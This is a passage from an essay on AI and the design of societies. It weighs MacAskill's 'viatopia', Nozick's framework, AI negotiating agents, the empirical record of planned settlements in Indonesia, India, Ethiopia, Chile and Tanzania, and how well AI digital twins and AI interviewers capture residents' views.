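Krier is concerned mainly with everyday conflicts, but a very capable AI could change a whole society within a few years. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that if this happens, people should aim for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He thinks people can agree on what would put a society in a good position before they agree on where it should end up, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

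Under his demanding formal definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, by which he means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a worthless one would just qualify. Nobody can measure this, so in practice people would have to rely mostly on his provisional list of conditions, which includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, keeping many futures open, and public debate in which better arguments win out over time.

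MacAskill rejects aiming at a fixed ideal because people have been bad at choosing one. Since Plato, each generation has been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and later generations have found many of its utopias repellent. He sees no reason to expect our generation to do better. Brasília's architects thought they were designing the city of the future, but within a generation critics were using it as an example of what to avoid.

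He also thinks Popper's approach would not be enough. The arrival of AI far more capable than people would create many huge problems at once, and a government that dealt with them one by one would have no way to rank them. It might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to make it safer. Piecemeal reform might favour the quick gain and damage the long-term future.

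A follower of Popper could fairly answer part of this by saying that a government can rank problems by how much suffering they cause without having a destination in mind, and that facing many problems at once is a reason to prefer reversible steps. MacAskill's point holds better for irreversible decisions, because mistakes in them couldn't be corrected later. His own list contains a similar difficulty, because he wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn and also wants to keep options open. If those institutions were faulty, their stability would make the faults harder to correct.

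### Who writes and enforces the rules

Some criticisms of blueprints also apply to frameworks. The land register that listed one owner for each field was a general rule that didn't prescribe a way of life, yet it took away a village's shared grazing. Any framework has to settle who can own land, what a community owes to people who leave it and what parents may keep from their children. Each answer makes some ways of life easier than others.

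Nozick accepts one fixed requirement, that his framework stay voluntary. He expects people to revise most of the rest, and he suggests that different parts of a country could try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another. Some rules also leave room for more ways of life than others. A law that recognised joint ownership would let one village share its pasture and another divide it up. The defence is therefore that a good framework leaves more for people to decide than a blueprint does, though it still has to settle some things.

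Nozick decided one of them in a way that many people would reject, by holding that the state may not tax one community to help another. His later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, likewise holds that a society may compel its members only to respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights against interference. But a family that cannot afford the bus fare can make little use of a right to leave a village. Someone could accept Nozick's argument for filtering and still want taxes to pay for the move, because a filter works badly if only the rich can use it.

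Somebody must also have the power to make communities follow the rules. Nozick wants a central authority to stop one community from seizing another, settle disputes between communities and protect each person's right to leave. He says he has nothing to add to the existing literature on how to control such an authority. This omission matters because the authority could itself suppress the communities it is meant to protect. In Tanzania, the national government banned the Ruvuma Development Association, whose fifteen villages were the sort of experiment Nozick wanted to protect.

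An AI enforcer might apply the rules more evenly than officials do, but it would also be more dangerous if it went wrong or if whoever controlled it wanted to favour one community. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill notes that a few people at a handful of AI companies now decide how AI systems use their discretion. He suggests giving the systems broad aims, such as keeping power widely spread and leaving people room to reflect, rather than a detailed view of the good life. That would make an AI less of a planner, but it would not give anyone outside the companies a say in choosing its aims.

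A framework could also fail even if everyone obeyed it. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers how advanced AI might affect a world of separate communities. One culture might spread until the others disappeared, perhaps helped by propaganda that AI had tailored to each person. Communities might then close themselves off in self-defence, using AI to screen every message from outside, and their members would no longer know what other communities they could move to. Both risks are speculative, but together they make the rules hard to write, because borders have to be open enough for people to move and closed enough for a small community to keep its character.

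Setting general rules could mean drafting them or making them. The existing checks on lawmakers still apply if AI drafts a land law, predicts who would lose by it and leaves the vote to the residents. But if AI makes the law itself, its rules would cover every community at once, and no one could escape them by moving.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

A framework that relies on bargaining tends to favour people with more money. When AI agents do the bargaining, it also favours people with better agents, and a resident whose agent negotiates badly could lose many small deals without learning why.

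Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. An AI interviewed each person before the agents negotiated, which they did without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers also ran three parallel markets that did not count. In two of the four markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

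The stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid the same owner $65 for a broken folding bike when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants did not notice the difference and rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one.

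This was a small trial among colleagues, and both models are now out of date. Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models in one family got better prices as both buyers and sellers. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated a supply chain, a more capable buyer made fairer deals, leaving more of the gain to the seller. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get better terms. More capable agents therefore do not always bargain harder, but this is only limited reassurance, because a company could train its agents to do so if customers paid for it.

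Krier answers that governments could give everyone a basic agent or credits to run one, much as they provide public defenders. He also expects agents to help poorer people act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, similarly hope that agents will give ordinary users the kind of help that only wealthy people can now buy from lawyers and brokers.

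A basic agent would narrow the gap without closing it, as public defenders do, and even the best agent would not make up for a lack of money. An agent would also be useless if the other side refused to deal with it. Pattison and colleagues report that online platforms already block users' agents through technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent, with restrictions only where these prevent a concrete harm. In a town where one company ran the clinic bookings and the buses, such a rule might matter more to residents than the quality of their agents.

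### Freedom inside an enclosure

*The Solved World*, an essay on the blog The Slow Panic, objects to this position even if the rules are fair and the AI is kind. A very capable AI might handle medicine and transport and deliberately leave people to run their own relationships, creative work and politics. The essay argues that people would not be free even in those parts of life, because the AI would have decided which of them to leave alone and how much difficulty was good for people. They would be living in "managed spaces within a managed world". A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly wanted fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme that an AI had dreamed up. The worry is that this arrangement is a form of domination, because the AI could take back whatever it had left to people.

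Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity answers part of this objection. Everyone lives under conditions they did not choose, and a fixed rule does not make anyone a captive. But the comparison does not fit an AI that could change the rules at any time, because people would depend on its continued restraint even if it had never interfered with them.

A better reply is that the objection starts with people choosing to limit what AI may do, but then assumes that the AI decides what to leave to them. If residents set the limits through their own institutions and can change them, the protected parts of life are no more an enclosure than freedom of religion is under a constitution.

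*The Solved World* also replies that people who set limits on such a system would need to know what those limits would do, and the system would probably know this better than they did. They might end up asking it where to draw the line. This problem seems serious for a system far beyond human understanding but small for today's town services, since a council can forbid an AI to choose children's schools without understanding its reasoning.

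### How much of the warning remains

Defenders of frameworks accept much of the warning from planned settlements. They agree that planners should not force a detailed way of life on anyone, and would say the same of an AI that knew far more than the planners did.

Supporters of this view would still let AI design settlements. An AI could plan a village in as much detail as Fourier did, with set mealtimes and a shared nursery, if the people who moved there had chosen it over real alternatives and could leave without severe hardship. Supporters also want AI to help improve laws and institutions, which a stricter reading of the warning from failed settlements would forbid.

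The distinction is hardest to apply to things that a whole town must share. Neighbours can belong to different religious communities, but they have to use the same sewers and traffic lights, so someone must choose one arrangement for everybody. Popper's small, reversible steps are more useful for such choices than Nozick's freedom to move. A platform such as Aion Sentia would include both kinds of service. Each resident could decline to plan a birthday dinner through the app, but could not opt out of the way it ran the town's buses.

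## How often planned settlements fail, and why

All four positions assume that planned settlements tend to go wrong, and they rely on many of the same cases. A few disasters can't show how often that happens. Economists have studied some less famous settlements by comparing people who moved there with similar people who did not. Their results help test the causes that the four positions disagree about.

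### Why famous failures give no failure rate

The failure rate of planned settlements is the share of all those built that failed. Histories of planning mostly cover the failures, because historians write books about a famine or a half-empty capital but rarely about a housing estate that works.

If failed settlements are more likely to become famous than successful ones, the famous cases can greatly overstate the failure rate. Suppose planners build 2,000 settlements and 100 of them (5 percent) fail badly. If half of the failures become famous but only one in a hundred of the successes does, there will be 50 famous failures and 19 famous successes. Judging by these cases alone would put the failure rate at 72 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chances that a settlement will become famous, so no simple adjustment can correct the bias.

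Successful planned settlements also stop looking planned. In the 1970s and 1980s the World Bank helped pay for new neighbourhoods in Tanzania, Senegal, Peru, Thailand and several other countries. Planners often laid out plots and basic services, and residents built the houses. After forty years of extensions and new shopfronts, a street in one of these neighbourhoods might look ordinary to a visitor.

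Planners, residents and economists may also judge the same settlement differently. A ministry may count the families it has housed, while a resident may care most about living near her sister. According to Henderson (2025), the World Bank stopped funding its new neighbourhoods because it recovered too little of its investment and critics said the neighbourhoods did little for poor people's land rights. Later research found that they had given middle-class residents good housing. Both judgements can be right, so whether these neighbourhoods count as failures depends on the criteria used.

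### Seabright's criticism of Scott

The economist Paul Seabright raised a similar problem in a 1999 review of Scott for the *London Review of Books*. He begins with a couple who bought a vineyard in the south of France in the early 1970s. They knew nothing about making wine, so they followed the advice of two professors, and critics were soon comparing their wine with the best in Bordeaux. Seabright says that when he starts telling people this story, nobody expects it to end well. People enjoy stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and he thinks this taste influenced Scott's choice of cases without Scott noticing.

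Seabright finds two arguments in Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. He accepts the first, that some planners did harm because they confused a tidy appearance with a good result. In Ethiopia, for example, officials made a farmer move his large, well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with its neighbours. But Seabright rejects the second, broader suggestion that every plan based on simplification must fail. He says Scott never quite asserts this but implies it by treating Soviet collective farms and modern scientific agriculture as the same kind of tragedy.

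A plan can fail by achieving less than its keenest supporters hoped, as nearly every plan does, or in the stronger sense that people would have been better off without it. Brasília clearly fell short of its planners' hopes, but many residents liked its safety and high standard of living, so it is much less clear that Brazil would have been better off without it. Seabright complains that Scott evades the same question about German forestry. The new forests suffered from disease but earned the state more money, at least for a time, and Scott does not say whether Germany would have done better without them.

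Local knowledge can also be wrong. Seabright mentions the belief in many poor countries that a dirty, rusting sickle is good enough for cutting a newborn's umbilical cord. He credits the great fall in infant deaths almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health, which replaced such practices. So planners sometimes save lives by overriding what residents believe.

A defender of Scott can answer much of this. The book's subtitle refers to "certain schemes", and Scott sets out to explain the worst disasters, not to estimate how common they are. Air accident investigators likewise study crashes to learn what went wrong, and the fact that most flights land safely is no objection to their work. Frequency may also matter less than scale. If one plan in fifty forces millions of people from their homes, a government has good reason to take precautions even if the other 49 work.

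This defence has a limit, because crash investigators who found a worn bolt in every wreck would also check whether aircraft that landed safely had worn bolts. On Scott's account, a country could meet all four of his conditions for disaster and still escape it. But we can't learn from his cases alone how common such countries were, or how much each condition added to the danger.

### What each suspected cause predicts

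Ignorance, unaccountable power and excessive detail each lead to different expectations about settlements outside Scott's list.

- If ignorance did most of the damage, settlements should do badly even when nobody has to live in them. Communities that willing members design for themselves should also struggle, because even they can't foresee how an untried way of life will turn out.
- If the main cause was planners' power over residents, settlements that people can refuse, leave or change should do clearly better than those that a government forces on them.
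- If the mistake was to plan in detail, the best results should come from plans that fix only plots, roads and pipes and leave people to build the rest.

These predictions overlap. A plan that specifies only the roads requires less knowledge than one that also specifies the houses, so its success would be consistent with blaming failures on either planners' ignorance or overly detailed plans. Likewise, people who can refuse a bad site protect themselves and also let the planner know that the site is bad.

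Testing any of the predictions requires a comparison group, because people who move to a new settlement usually differ from those who stay behind. They may be poorer, younger or more ambitious, and would have led different lives even if they had not moved. Researchers therefore look for cases where a lottery, a boundary or an accident of timing determined who moved.

### Volunteers on unfamiliar soil

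Indonesia's transmigration programme shows the harm that planners' ignorance can do even when almost all the settlers are volunteers. Between 1979 and 1988 the government moved two million people, most of them poor labourers with no land, from the crowded islands of Java and Bali to new farming villages on the country's other islands. Each household got free transport, a house, two hectares of farmland and supplies for the first few seasons.

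The settlers could not choose where they went, and officials made little attempt to match them to the land. Families waited in transit camps for a few days and then left for whichever site had just opened. In one survey of 348 families about to leave, 82 percent knew nothing about the soil or climate of their destination.

This haphazard process created something close to an experiment, which Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Skill Transferability, Migration, and Development*. They scored 814 of the villages by how closely the land resembled that of the settlers' birth districts, using features such as rainfall, temperature, slope and soil acidity. Villages whose match was better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages, grew about 20 percent more rice per hectare, an extra half tonne compared with an average of 2.5 tonnes.

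The match made almost no difference to crops such as rubber and palm oil, which farmers grow in much the same way everywhere. This suggests that the better-matched villages grew more rice because their farmers' knowledge still applied, as Scott's account of *mētis* would predict, and not simply because they had better farmers. The effect on rice was still present in the 2001–2 harvests, more than a decade after the last settlers arrived.

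Bazzi and colleagues then simulated a better allocation, going through the villages one by one and filling each with the best-matched settlers still available. In the simulation, total rice production rose by 27 percent. The program needed only the settlers' birthplaces and a good soil map, not their knowledge of growing rice, so part of the loss came from ignorance that computers can now remedy fairly easily. The loss also came from the belief of many Indonesian planners that Javanese and Balinese farmers would outperform the locals in any conditions, which gave those planners no reason to consult a soil map.

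The programme as a whole is harder to judge. When oil revenues collapsed in the mid-1980s, the government cut the budget and left many of its chosen areas without settlers. Bazzi and colleagues compared villages in those areas with villages that had received settlers. The settled villages had about twice the population density and produced roughly 60 percent more by value, but they grew no more per hectare, and satellite images showed no significant difference in night-time light, a rough sign of income. Planners who wanted to populate the islands and grow more food could call this a success. So could many settlers, since 71 percent of those surveyed in 1984 said their incomes had risen. An economist hoping for more productive farming would be disappointed. None of these measures covers the people who already lived on the islands.

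### Housing on the edge of the city

Lotteries have also placed volunteers in planned housing. In 1987 a trade union for poor women in Ahmedabad, India, held a draw for houses among members who rolled cigarettes at home, and 110 of the 497 entrants won. Six years later the city's development authority finished the winners' houses on vacant land 7.5 miles from the centre. The rent was less than half what the losers were paying on average.

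Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, surveyed 443 of the women or their families in 2007, fourteen years after the houses were ready. Of the lottery winners, 34 percent had never moved in and another 32 percent had moved in and left. The houses were better than the losers' homes, but winners as a group had no higher incomes, no better health and no better schooling for their children than the losers did.

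Distance from other people seems to have been the main problem. Winners saw their grown-up children less often and were 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to know someone who would lend them money or goods. Of those who left and gave a reason, 76 percent mentioned some form of isolation. The plan also made ownership very unlikely. Tenants could become owners after 20 years only if all 110 winners stayed and paid their rent every month, so nobody ever received a title.

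These women had campaigned for the housing, and every winner made the down payment. The settlement was still not a success, but their consent meant that a family who disliked the new place could return to the city, which probably explains why the damage was small. The women knew a great deal about their own lives, yet many misjudged how they would feel about living there, though they had entered the draw before anyone knew where the houses would be.

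A much larger scheme in Ethiopia turned out better. The government has allocated more than 200,000 subsidised flats in Addis Ababa by lottery, most of them on farmland at the city's edge. *The Demand for and Impacts of Government Housing* (Franklin, 2025) followed winners and losers for eight years. More than half of the winners moved in. Winning improved housing considerably but had no effect on employment, income or children's education. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, gives the sample for the first few years as 1,564 households in its summary, *Housing Lottery to Increase Demand for Formal Government Housing and Improve Welfare*.

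Three years after the move, winners had weaker ties with their neighbours and felt less supported. After eight years most of this difference had gone, and the winners quarrelled less with neighbours than the losers did and joined more community groups. A study that ended at three years would have found only the isolation. The complaints about Brasília that Scott repeats also came from its first generation, so the city's newness may have caused them as much as its design did. But Ahmedabad's winners were still isolated after fourteen years, so time does not always help.

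Franklin suggests several reasons for the contrast. The Ethiopian estates were big and dense enough to attract jobs and minibuses, and they had good transport to the centre. Winners could also let their flats legally, and J-PAL reports that 39 percent did so. A family that would have been lonely on the outskirts could take the rent and stay where it was. Because families did not have to move, some of the planners' mistakes did them little harm.

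Families in Santiago had no such choice. Between 1979 and 1984 Chile's military government set out to clear the capital's slums. Where it could, it built new homes on the site of the old slum. Elsewhere it evicted families and gave them similar homes in large projects, mostly at the city's edge. The government chose between the two for each slum, based on factors such as flood risk and land value, and moved about two-thirds of the families. Anyone who refused lost their place in the programme and was evicted anyway.

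*Sent Away* (Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera, 2025) traced 33,624 people who were children in these slums and compared those whose slums had been equally likely to be cleared. In the paper's latest estimates (2026), children who moved got 0.62 fewer years of schooling and earned 10.2 percent less as adults than those who did not. The 2025 version estimated the lost earnings at almost twice the cost of the house the family received.

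The dictatorship alone can't explain this earnings gap, since it ruled both groups and neither chose its new home. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera attribute nearly two-thirds of it to poorer neighbourhoods, greater distance from jobs and from the old slum, broken networks and the size of the new projects. When the city later opened an underground station near the displaced families, the gap shrank by 20 to 40 percent within ten years. The study has no group whose slums the government left alone, so it can't show whether either policy was better than doing nothing.

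Being forced to move does not always hurt children. In *Moved to Opportunity*, Chyn (2016) studied Chicago families who had to leave their public housing because the authorities were demolishing it. The families received vouchers for private housing, and their children grew up to earn 16 percent more than children from nearby public housing that was left standing. Either of two differences could explain why these results differ from those in Santiago. The vouchers let the Chicago families choose where to go, which would fit the view that planners' power is to blame. The Chicago families were also leaving a very deprived area, whereas the government in Santiago moved families into one.

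Poor locations sometimes resulted from the price or scarcity of land rather than from planners' ignorance. One aim of the Chilean programme was to build where land was cheap, which is usually far from jobs. In Ahmedabad, the hardest part of the project was finding a site. A better-informed planner might have predicted the harm, but would still have needed the money for land nearer the centre.

### Plots, roads and pipes

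The clearest success among these programmes left most of the building to residents. In this one, Tanzania's government began laying out new urban neighbourhoods in the 1970s, the same decade in which it forced millions of farmers into villages. With World Bank money, it marked out plots on empty land at the edges of seven cities and supplied water mains and mostly unpaved roads. People paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses.

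*Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods* (Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2020) examined twelve of these neighbourhoods more than thirty years later. It compared houses inside each boundary with houses up to 500 metres outside it, on land that was also empty when the project began. Places so close together have much the same climate, soil and access to the city, so the project probably caused any sudden change at the boundary.

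In satellite images of all seven cities, buildings inside the boundary were larger and more regularly laid out than those outside. In the three cities surveyed in detail, houses inside the boundary covered about 50 percent more ground and were 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the project had not supplied. Michaels and colleagues estimate that in Dar es Salaam the project raised land values by at least $75 per square metre and cost no more than $13 per square metre.

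One of these measures is biased towards planned settlements, because the researchers counted a regular layout as a sign of quality. Scott would object that officials like straight rows, but that the rows are not evidence of how people live in the houses. The findings on size, electricity, and surviving roads and water connections do not depend on how regular the layout looks.

Better-off people may also have bought property in the planned areas. The programme excluded the poorest households from the start, and some richer ones moved in later. To allow for this, Michaels and colleagues compared houses that belonged to the same owner inside and outside the planned areas, which reduced the difference in quality by about a third. The planned areas had not become districts only for the rich, since 45 percent of adults there had no more than a primary education in 2012. The study can't rule out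 that some of the gain came at the expense of other parts of the city.

People who built outside the boundary knew their own needs as well as those inside did, but they had no way to act together. No single household can keep a strip of land free for a road that its neighbours will need in ten years. This result shows that leaving people to rely on their local knowledge has drawbacks too. It doesn't contradict Scott, who accepts that transport networks may need central direction.

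The same programme spent about as much per square metre on twelve existing slums, which now have no better housing than the areas around them. Their roads and pipes seem to have decayed. Michaels and colleagues think residents who already had a poor house had less reason to replace it, and many could not afford to. The slums also received no formal plots. This result is less certain than the one for new neighbourhoods, because a fair comparison group is harder to find for places where people already lived.

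### Communities designed by their members

Residents in all of these programmes joined a plan that somebody else had drawn up. Communities founded by their own members are a better test of whether coercion was the main problem, because the members choose the design and can abandon it.

Some well-known planned settlements failed quickly, while others lasted for generations. In 1825 the mill owner Robert Owen opened a cooperative community at New Harmony, Indiana, which broke up within a few years amid disputes about work and property. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up marriage and private property, kept communities going in the United States for more than two centuries. Israel's first kibbutz has lasted since 1910. Many kibbutzim have survived by dropping parts of their original design, such as equal pay and the separate houses where children slept.

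New Harmony shows that a plan can fail even when nobody is forced to follow it, as the ignorance view predicts. But its failure did far less harm than Tanzania's villages because unhappy members could leave, which fits the view that power turns a mistake into a disaster. Nozick would not count New Harmony against his framework, since he expects people to try many communities and reject most of them.

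These cases, like Scott's, are not a representative sample. The record of voluntary communities may be biased in the opposite direction, towards success, because a group that quarrelled and dispersed in its first winter may have left no trace. Calculating a survival rate would require a list that included every community from its founding. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. Traditionally, a kibbutz member who left could not take a share of the common property, so some members may have stayed because they could not afford to leave.

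### Which causes the evidence supports

The programmes with comparison groups differ in several ways at once:

| Programme | Could residents refuse? | What planners fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian villages | Yes, but they could not choose the site | Site, house and farm plot | More people and output, no higher yields |
| Ahmedabad houses | Yes | Site and house | Better housing, weaker networks, no higher income |
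| Addis Ababa flats | Yes, and they could let the flat | Site and flat | Better housing, networks that recovered |
| Santiago projects | No | Site and house | Less schooling and lower pay than families rehoused on site |
| Tanzanian plots | Yes | Plot, road and water main | Better houses and more valuable land |

None of these programmes was a disaster on the scale of those Scott describes, but we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. Economists study programmes that held a lottery or left good records, and governments that burn people's houses seldom hold lotteries, so violent programmes are probably underrepresented.

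Ignorance clearly causes losses even without coercion. Indonesia's volunteers grew less rice than they could have because officials sent them to unfamiliar land. The loss was serious, but even the worst-matched villages grew enough to live on. Ignorance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the worst cases, although Indonesia's planners may simply have known more than Tanzania's.

The evidence on power is mostly about how much harm a bad plan does. People who could turn down a home, leave it or rent it out avoided much of that harm. But the Ahmedabad houses were not worth living in even though people were free to refuse them, and no study here compares the same settlement with and without force. Santiago comes closest to such a comparison, but the families the government moved also ended up in worse places.

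The Tanzanian plots had the least detailed plan and the best results, as people who blame detail would expect. But the Addis Ababa flats also did fairly well, and planners there decided everything down to the walls. The Tanzanian plots went to people who wanted them and could pay, on sites planners had chosen for their access to jobs and main roads, so their success might be due as much to consent or location as to the lack of detail.

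The argument about detail is also about far more than houses. Fourier planned mealtimes, and Brasília's architects planned where neighbours would meet. None of the programmes in the table tried to decide how people would eat, worship or bring up children, so the programmes are good evidence about housing and farmland but only indirect evidence about designed ways of life. Using an AI system to arrange people's days would be closer to what Fourier planned than to laying water mains in Tanzania.

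A better test would change one thing at a time. Suppose a city is about to build eight groups of homes, all equally far from the centre, and has more willing applicants than places. Each group could get either finished houses or serviced plots, months of consultation with the applicants or none, and a residents' committee with the power to change the plan or no such committee. Each of the eight combinations would occur once, and a lottery would decide who went where. With only one group of each kind, a single bad neighbour or broken pump could mislead the researchers, so several cities would have to run the same test.

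Researchers could not ethically add a group whom the police moved by force. Tanzania's history may provide a substitute, because the government made village life compulsory in December 1973. Researchers could compare villages that people joined willingly just before that date with villages on similar land that officials filled just after it. The planners would have known about equally little in both cases. But the later moves were more hurried, and the earlier settlers were probably keener on village life, so researchers would have to separate the effects of haste and enthusiasm from those of force.

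## Whether AI systems can learn what residents know and want

Indonesia's officials could have prevented much of the loss in the rice harvest with a soil map and a list of birthplaces. People who think AI can correct planners' ignorance expect it to supply knowledge that no map contains, including what residents want. This involves several tasks, and an AI system could do some well and others badly.

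Suppose a town is considering replacing its weekly street market with a covered food hall that opens every day. A planner might want to predict how a stallholder would answer a survey about the hall. It would also help to learn things she has never mentioned, such as that she comes partly to see her sister at the next stall. Someone has to know how the market works in practice, for instance that lorries can unload only because the baker lends them his yard. Someone also has to foresee whether the stallholder will like the hall after working in it for two years. Most research so far is about predicting survey answers.

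### Predicting what a person will say

Planners call a computer model of a place a digital twin, and researchers use the same term for a language model that imitates one person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire about subjects such as politics, religion and family, and the researchers compared their answers with the twins' answers. The participants took the survey again two weeks later, because people often change their answers and it would be unfair to expect a twin to match someone better than that person matches themselves.

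The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent. This was the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy in repeating their answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. On the same scale, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83 percent for twins built from the interviews alone and 74 percent for twins built only from demographic facts, so the interviews added about 9 points.

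In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a revision that used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They compared the following ways of answering 150 of the survey's questions:

| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer every time | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
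| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the 2024 scale, the best of these twins would score about 92 percent, but always giving the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, would score 75 percent. A more informative measure is the improvement from adding interviews and survey answers, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between a twin with only demographic facts and the people themselves. The interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

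Interviews did not help predict what people would do with real money. Participants played five games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give a stranger. Twins with the fullest information were wrong by an average of 29 percent of the possible range, compared with 27 percent for twins with only demographic facts and 28 percent for guessing the average choice every time. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 21 percent. Planners often care more about what residents will do than what they say, so good survey results are only partly reassuring.

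In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and put the same new questions to their twins. The topics ranged from sharing misinformation to accepting algorithms that screen job applicants. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83. By this measure, the hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing. Twins given those answers averaged 0.748, and twins given only demographic facts averaged 0.746. A model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

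They did help a little to tell people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two neighbours rate their need for a clinic at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins correctly show which neighbour needs it more, but overstate how much both need it.

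The two studies' results may differ partly because of the models they used. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is now old, though they got no better results from several others, including Gemini 3 Pro. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interviews, but the remaining questions and the interviews both covered people's lives and general opinions. Peng and colleagues asked about many things their participants had never discussed. A planner who proposes a food hall to people who have never used one must likewise predict their views on something they have likely not discussed, so Peng and colleagues' results may be the better guide, even if newer models would score higher.

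Some of the twins' errors would also mislead a planner in a predictable direction. Peng and colleagues found that twins gave answers more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated did, and rated online advertising as less intrusive. The twins were also less accurate for people with less money or education. A company that tested an app such as MAIA on twins like these might hear too few objections, especially from poorer residents. Better information may correct part of this. In Park and colleagues' study, adding the interviews and survey answers narrowed the accuracy gaps between income and education groups until they were no larger than the differences in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own answers.

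For many decisions, a planner needs to know how many people want something but may not need to know who they are. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that estimates how a group's answers to a survey question will divide, without interviewing anyone. On questions the researchers had held back, about 4.5 percent of the answers would have had to change for the estimates to match the real surveys. Using the national figure instead gave an error of about 5.6 percent. The improvement is small, but the model can run on a laptop.

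A planner may also need to know things that totals don't show. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built digital twins of people in a long-running Dutch survey from their earlier answers and tested the twins against the same people's later answers. The twins helped match the overall spread of answers, especially on stable values, but they were limited at predicting individuals and failed to reproduce which answers tended to go together. A planner using them might learn roughly how many residents want an evening clinic and how many have no car, but not whether these are the same residents. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, adds that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual, since it may only have learned how people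 usually answer.

### Drawing out what people have not said

A good interviewer can learn things that no form covers, but until recently a city could not afford to interview everyone. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its AI system Claude to be interviewed by Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Claude asked everyone the same questions about what they wanted from AI and what they feared, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Anthropic had earlier tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals.

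The follow-up questions often brought out a different aim. Many people first said they wanted to get more done at work, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, some talked about their families. An office worker in Colombia described cooking with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A planner who had heard only the first answer might have built a shared office.

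It is hard to tell how many of these people already had the deeper aim in mind and how many found one because the interviewer asked. If you ask people why they want to answer emails faster, most will name a more important goal. Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories, so if it tended to misread a certain kind of answer, it could do so at both stages. Interviewing the same people again, with a human interviewer and differently worded questions, would show how stable the deeper aims were.

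The participants were far from representative of the world's population. About 38,000 lived in North America or Western Europe and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than a billion people. The interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, and all of them were active Claude users. The interviews therefore missed people without internet access, people who had given up on AI and anyone who would not talk to a machine. If a town ran its services through an app, its plan might serve these people worst.

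Anthropic rated 67 percent of those interviewed as positive about AI, but in a separate Anthropic survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Both findings can be true because someone can like AI and distrust the companies. A town that interviewed only keen users of its app could therefore easily mistake their enthusiasm for public consent to let the app's operator decide.

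There is better evidence that AI interviews collect useful material. Park and colleagues report that in pilot tests, their AI interviewer's transcripts worked as well for predicting answers as those of trained human interviewers. When they deleted 80 percent of each transcript at random, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A town could probably learn a good deal from half an hour with each willing resident, although such a short interview might miss the rare facts that matter most to one household.

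Residents might also speak less freely to a town's operator than Anthropic's users did to a researcher. Anthropic removed identifying details before its staff analysed the interviews, but a system that books clinic appointments has to identify its users. A woman might say in an anonymous interview that she walks to the well to get away from her mother-in-law, but she would be unwise to say so to an app her whole family uses.

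### Laying out neighbourhoods

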